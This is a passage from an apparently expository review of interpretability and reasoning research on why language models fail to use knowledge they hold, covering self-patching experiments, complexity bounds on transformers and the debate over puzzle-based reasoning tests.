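Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, suggest that the layer at which information is available also matters. Both explanations so far treat a fact as either present or absent for a question. The researchers fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts that were almost entirely new to the models, then asked questions that required two of the facts. For example, a model learned that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and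 that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. They then asked it which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

They call the difference between remembering the facts and answering such questions the knowing-using gap. The gap includes a delay as well as lower accuracy. When the 1.5B Qwen model learned the facts for one question at a time, it memorised them after an average of 10.9 passes through the training data. It answered only about a third of the chained questions by the end of training, and those took an average of 16.9.

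To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model, the researchers used self-patching:

1. Give the model the chained question and save its hidden states for the word "embryo" at one layer, say layer 27.
2. Run the same question again, but stop at another layer, say layer 18.
3. Replace the hidden states for "embryo" there with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check whether the answer is now "mecasermin".
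5. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The saved states come from the same model and the same question, so the patch supplies no outside information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the models had learned 1,000 biomedical facts at once. For the last column, the researchers inserted a hidden state from an unrelated question.

| Model | Single facts | Chained questions | With written steps | Self-patching | Unrelated patch |
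|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 99.8 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 44.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 99.7 | 11.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 | 18.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.6 | 12.4 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 19.4 |

The self-patching scores are upper limits, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. With 36 layers, the 3B model allowed 1,296 attempts per question, while the unrelated patch allowed only 36 because it always went into the layer it came from. A better comparison varied which word was patched. Among chained questions the 7B model had failed, patching the name of the starting entity recovered 64%, and patching a random word recovered 14%.

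Dai and colleagues also repeated self-patching throughout training. Before the model memorised the facts, patching rarely helped. At the moment of memorisation in 43 Qwen runs that eventually succeeded, at least one patch produced the full answer in 63% of cases, while the unpatched model was right in 5%. The researchers argue that the model first stores a new fact at layers that suit simple recall. Once it has memorised the fact, its training error is close to zero, so little pressure remains to make the information available at the middle layers, where the model combines facts.

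The patch may instead help by giving the model more computation. Moving a state from layer 27 back to layer 18 lets the layers in between process it twice, which could help because a chained question requires two lookups in sequence. Extra computation can't explain every success, because moving early states forward to the middle layers also worked, even though it skips layers.

The researchers also changed the training, which gave them evidence that does not depend on finding the best patch for each question. They added a penalty that pulls the starting entity's hidden state at a middle layer towards its state at a later one. The models still trained only on single facts and were tested without patching. Accuracy on chained questions rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in the 3B Qwen model, and from 8.9% to 10.6% in the smallest Llama. The information was therefore at least partly usable, though the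 models still failed most of the questions. In early trials, pulling a middle layer towards an earlier one also helped, so the benefit does not depend on the information coming from a late layer.

### Telling divided storage from failed access

The three accounts use different evidence that a model has stored something, and they cover different facts.

| Study | Evidence of storage | Why a question fails | Facts tested |
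|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues | The model completes the original passage | The question does not lead to the fact | Wikipedia facts, popular and obscure |
| Elhelo and colleagues, search for components | Switching off certain components removes the answer | Each format relies partly on its own components | Facts the model recalls in every format |
| Dai and colleagues | Moving a hidden state brings out the answer | The information is not available where the model combines facts | New facts from fine-tuning |

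They agree that a model can hold information that a particular question does not bring out, and that extra steps often help. All three are evidence against the idea that a model's knowledge works like a database in which any question finds the same record equally well. They disagree about facts that a model can complete in a passage but can't give when asked. Calderon and colleagues would say that the model has stored such a fact but can't retrieve it, whereas on Elhelo and colleagues' view it may have stored the fact only for completing text.

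If a model succeeds only when it can think before answering, that doesn't show whether it stores a fact once or separately for each format. A model with one record may need the extra text to find it, while a model with divided storage may write out a sentence in the format it knows and copy the answer from there. The difference matters in practice because, if storage is divided, a developer who tries to delete a dangerous fact by training on open questions may leave it intact for other formats.

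A better test would teach a model a new format using some facts, then test it on other facts in that format without letting it write out intermediate steps. If the model succeeds, it must already have had usable information about those other facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments have this design, and their results differ by task. Retrieval worked for people the model had not practised on, which is consistent with earlier failures to access stored information. Accuracy on inverse search stayed near zero, as we would expect if the model had never stored a link in that direction.

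Success on unpractised facts would not show whether the old and new formats share a record. Researchers could test this by switching off the components that a fact needs in the old format, this time without requiring that other formats keep working. They would have to leave other facts about the same subject intact, since a model that no longer recognises "France" will fail every question about it. If the new format fails too, the two formats probably share a record; if it still works, the model probably had a second copy.

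## Whether the gaps show limits of the architecture

A model's architecture is the fixed plan of its calculations, including how many layers it has and how each layer uses earlier tokens. Training sets the weights within that plan. If the architecture stops a model from using what it knows, more training and better prompts will not help. But poor training, an unhelpful prompt or a faulty test can produce the same failure.

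### Four claims that a failure could support

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture cannot represent the solution | A proof that no weights solve the task, at the size tested and in the steps allowed | One set of weights that solves it |
| The architecture can, but training does not find the solution | The same architecture succeeds with hand-built weights or different training | A proof that no such weights exist |
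| Training finds the solution, but ordinary prompting does not bring it out | Another prompt, or another way of reading the output, succeeds without supplying the answer | Success comes only after training that could have taught the answer |
| The test is at fault | The failure disappears when researchers correct the items or the scoring | The failure remains on clear, solvable items |

No number of failed models can prove that an architecture cannot represent a solution, because other weights might work. The earlier experiments mostly support other claims. Restricting how many positions the orbit model could see made the force easier to read from its hidden states, which suggests that training conditions contributed to the gap. A reminder greatly improved Llama's predictions about Mary, and a single new threshold corrected most of Qwen3-0.6B's YES-or-NO answers, so each model had some ability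 that ordinary prompting did not reveal. All five architectures in the Othello experiments scored low on the inductive bias probe, so the cause was not specific to transformers.

### Zhang's case for a limit

When asked to compare 9.11 with 9.9, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and compared the same two numbers correctly as an example. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, calls this gap "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that it will persist in larger models because it comes from how language models are built and trained. The argument has three steps, which rest on different kinds of support.

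| Step | Proved | Measured | Asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual averaging: each token starts with one list of numbers for all its uses | Nothing | Number tokens in Llama 2 7B lie at irregular distances from each other | Later layers cannot reliably undo the mixing |
| Pattern storage: layers memorise results instead of computing them | One common type of layer cannot multiply all numbers exactly | Hidden states approach their final form gradually | Training has to end in memorisation |
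| Separate pathways: training treats describing an algorithm and running it alike | Nothing | Descriptions and worked sums have different hidden states | Descriptions cannot guide calculation |

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the model. Zhang argues that because "9.11" occurs in dates, software versions and sums, training settles on a compromise embedding that suits none of these uses well. Llama 2 continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". Zhang also reports that "10" is closer to "1" (0.20) than to "9" (0.55), and that "6" is closer to "10" (0.59) than to "7" (0.40). If these figures are distances, as the paper calls them, the second comparison is backwards, because "6" would be closer to "7".

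Every later layer revises the embeddings using the surrounding text, so even badly arranged embeddings are only a starting point. The prompt "9.11 is a" contains nothing to suggest arithmetic, so the completions show the model's default association but not whether the model can override it. Zhang accepts that transformers trained only on arithmetic do better with suitable embeddings, and attributes this to their training data, which contains no other kinds of text.

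The proof about multiplication concerns the feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately. With a common design called ReLU, such a layer is piecewise linear, which means that within any one region of inputs it computes

g(x, y) = ax + by + c

Raising *x* by 1 then always adds the same amount, *a*, to the layer's output. But the product *xy* grows by *y*, which varies, so the layer cannot multiply all numbers exactly.

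The proof is correct, but a language model does not have to multiply all numbers in one layer. The school method needs only the 100 products of two digits, along with carrying, and a ReLU layer can match any finite table exactly. Zhang also notes that the analysis may not apply to other designs. Llama 2, the model in the measurements, uses one of these. Its feed-forward layers multiply one weighted sum by a curved function of another, *s(x) = x / (1 + e^−x)*. Since *s(x) − s(−x) = x*, two such units are enough for an exact product:

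y·s(x) − y·s(−x) = xy

Zhang gives a proof sketch for the claim that training leads to memorisation. Attention moves information between positions by taking weighted averages. Zhang reasons that no average of the embeddings of "43", "×", "78" and "=" can point towards "3354", so the feed-forward layers have to memorise the answer. This does not follow, because attention averages transformed versions of the hidden states, not the embeddings. The sketch then relies on a theorem that guarantees accuracy only on the training examples, which does not prove that the model will fail on new problems.

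In Llama 2, the similarity between a layer's hidden state and the final one rose from about 0.07 to 0.48 during arithmetic. Zhang interprets this as the gradual assembly of stored patterns, but a network that carried out an algorithm in stages could produce the same rise, so the measurements do not distinguish between the two explanations.

To show that describing and calculating use separate pathways, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, a bare sum and a short word problem with its result. The instructions formed their own clusters in Llama 2's hidden states, but they also differ from the sums in vocabulary and length, so almost any model of text would separate them. Zhang did not alter the hidden states to test whether information can pass from one kind of text to the other. Even if it cannot, Zhang attributes the separation to the training objective, and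 the same architecture might give a different result if trained on another objective.

Zhang's own multiplication experiment is the best test of the claim. The prompt broke the problem into steps, and the models could not use tools. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers.

| Model | 5 digits, direct answer | 5 digits, with steps | 10 digits, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 5 | 0 |
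| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 100 | 0 |

Claude and Gemini could also write a correct breakdown for ten-digit numbers by themselves, so their failure to complete it is a real gap between stating a method and carrying it out. But their near-perfect results with five digits contradict the idea that instructions cannot guide calculation. With ten digits, they got at least 95% of the individual steps right, but errors in the last addition made every final answer wrong. Even with a 90% chance of getting each of about 20 columns right, they would get the total right only 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), so the failures could come from unreliable steps in a long calculation.

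Zhang also cites o3, which scored 87.5% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Two scores from one model cannot show whether the limit is in its architecture or its training.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Mathematicians have proved some limits on what transformers can compute. A transformer runs through its layers once to produce each token. A longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel, but the number of successive steps stays the same. A bound on a single pass describes which problems a model can solve in that fixed number of steps as inputs grow without limit.

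The usual bound is TC⁰, the class of problems that a family of circuits can solve if their depth stays fixed, their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, and their components can do simple counting, such as checking whether most of their inputs are 1. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that such circuits can closely approximate any transformer of fixed depth. Its example is deciding whether two points in a network are connected, a problem that most complexity theorists believe is outside TC⁰, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it in one pass for networks of every size.

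Suppose the input lists the one-way streets of a city, and the question is whether a car can get from A to B. A model could join pairs of streets into two-street routes in one round, then join those into routes of four in the next, then eight. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 streets, but any fixed number of rounds will miss longer ones. However, the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the route's length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows at this rate can solve the problem. Widening the layers instead would probably take an impractically large increase.

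Writing out intermediate steps changes the bound because the model reads each new token in its next pass and can continue from there. The table gives the main results for idealised models, as summarised in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), where *n* is the input length.

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
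| Proportional to *n* | At most those a computer can solve in time proportional to *n*² |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly those a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

Writing out a few steps therefore adds little, but a long enough calculation removes the bound for most practical problems. The results guarantee only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The bounds also depend on how precisely the model stores numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a tighter bound for models with fixed precision, which cannot tell in one pass whether a count is odd or even once the input is long enough.

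Zhang also appeals to these bounds, but mistakenly places multiplication outside TC⁰, arguing that carrying has to happen one digit at a time. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) cites earlier work on fixed-depth circuits for division and for multiplying many numbers, and multiplying two numbers is an easier problem. A trained model may still multiply badly, but the TC⁰ bound cannot explain why.

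A limit on what a model can compute in one pass also cannot explain by itself why the model passes one test of some knowledge and fails another, since both tests run through the same layers. It could do so only if one test requires more successive steps or leaves less room to write them down. For example, a model might describe how to search a map but be unable to answer in one word whether two places in a huge city are connected. The limit could explain that failure, but the tests would not meet the information criterion, because one requires a method and the other requires the result of running it.

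Most of the gaps in earlier experiments involve short problems, such as a two-sentence story, so a bound that applies as inputs grow ever longer has little bearing on them. When a new decision threshold corrects a model's answers, the model had already separated the true conclusions from the false ones in the forward pass that gave the wrong answer, so the calculation must have fit in that pass.

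The fixed order of the layers is a more plausible architectural cause of some gaps, because information moves only forward through them in a single pass. This may explain why Dai and colleagues' models had trouble combining new facts. But a change in training helped, so the order did not make success impossible.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about limits began in June 2025 with a study from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules:

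- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line by sliding and jumping, in at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take *n* actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too.
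- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored close to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less before answering, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the models were given the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, they still failed at roughly the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues considered this especially striking because following a method should be easier than finding one.

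In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) attributed the failures to the tests. With a boat that holds three, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original study counted every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short, and quoted one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one.

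The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and the revised version of the Apple study drops those puzzles. The objection about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000, and he accepts that most models failed well before they reached it. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first mistake usually came at around move 40, so the models were making errors, not just stopping early. The programs come from only a few trials by Lawsen, and they show that models can state the method, which is common in textbooks, but not that they can carry it out.

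Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. In River Crossing, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can ferry all the others across in turn. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

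### Why accuracy falls so suddenly

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found sudden drops in accuracy on nine puzzles with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They argue that if the models followed an algorithm, accuracy should decline gradually as puzzles get harder. But they note that if a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its chance of completing the puzzle is about *p* raised to the number of moves. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows how this affects a model that knows the algorithm but makes occasional slips.

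| Disks | Moves | Success if each move is 99% reliable | Success if 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A sudden drop is therefore no evidence that a model lacks the algorithm. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by giving models a simple rule for which disk to move. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds that the last 1 is third from the right, and moves the third disk. The disks had shuffled labels so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed on long sequences, and the results fitted a formula for small random errors that add up.

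Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, removed the need for planning. They gave models a list of common words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Errors also made further errors more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the conversation, accuracy on later turns fell, even for larger models.

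Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, and they could handle far more steps in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture but further training in reasoning, managed over 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100. The difference between the two DeepSeek models cannot come from the architecture alone, and it fits the formal results, since written steps give a model more passes.

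Random slips at a constant rate do not fully explain the failures. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with 10. In River Crossing, it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so models have had little practice with them. If so, the failure is partly due to training.

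The puzzles show that reasoning models can know a procedure and still follow it unreliably, and Utsho and colleagues' results extend this to models from late 2025, but this evidence does not show that a transformer cannot follow the procedure. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system split the task into single moves and had several model calls vote on each one. This is a success for the whole system rather than for one model working alone, but it would have been impossible if the models could not reliably choose the next move.

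### Two networks that draw the same picture

Training can also affect how a network reaches its answers, even when the answers are identical. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared small networks that each produce one picture, such as a skull, by calculating the colour at every point. Some of the networks came from a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained other networks of the same architecture in the ordinary way to reproduce those pictures.

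The networks produced matching pictures but worked differently inside. In the network that people had bred, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth. Similar changes in the trained network tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, for example by drawing each eye of a symmetrical face separately. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, so that changing an eye also bends the jaw. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, even in large models. If so, a model could answer familiar questions correctly but fail when a small change makes the answer depend on a piece that doesn't encode the rule.

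The comparison is good evidence that an architecture does not determine how a network organises what it learns. It is weaker evidence against ordinary training, because each trained network learned from only one finished picture, whereas people had selected the bred networks through a long series of pictures. That selection may have favoured networks that were easy to vary. Training on many related pictures might have produced a better-organised network.

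The opposing view, which Kumar and colleagues call representational optimism, is that internal representations improve as models and their training data grow. Results from language models are mixed. Replacing Claude's internal representation of one country with that of another sometimes changed its answers to several kinds of question, as if those answers relied on one shared representation. Elhelo and colleagues' experiments suggest instead that models use partly separate components for each format. Neither result shows how common fractured representations are in large models.

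Testing models' outputs on familiar data cannot settle whether the gaps show limits of the architecture. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two networks can agree on all observed data and still respond differently when researchers change something inside them. A fairer test would be to train one architecture to the same accuracy in several ways, then compare the resulting models on altered problems and after the same internal changes.
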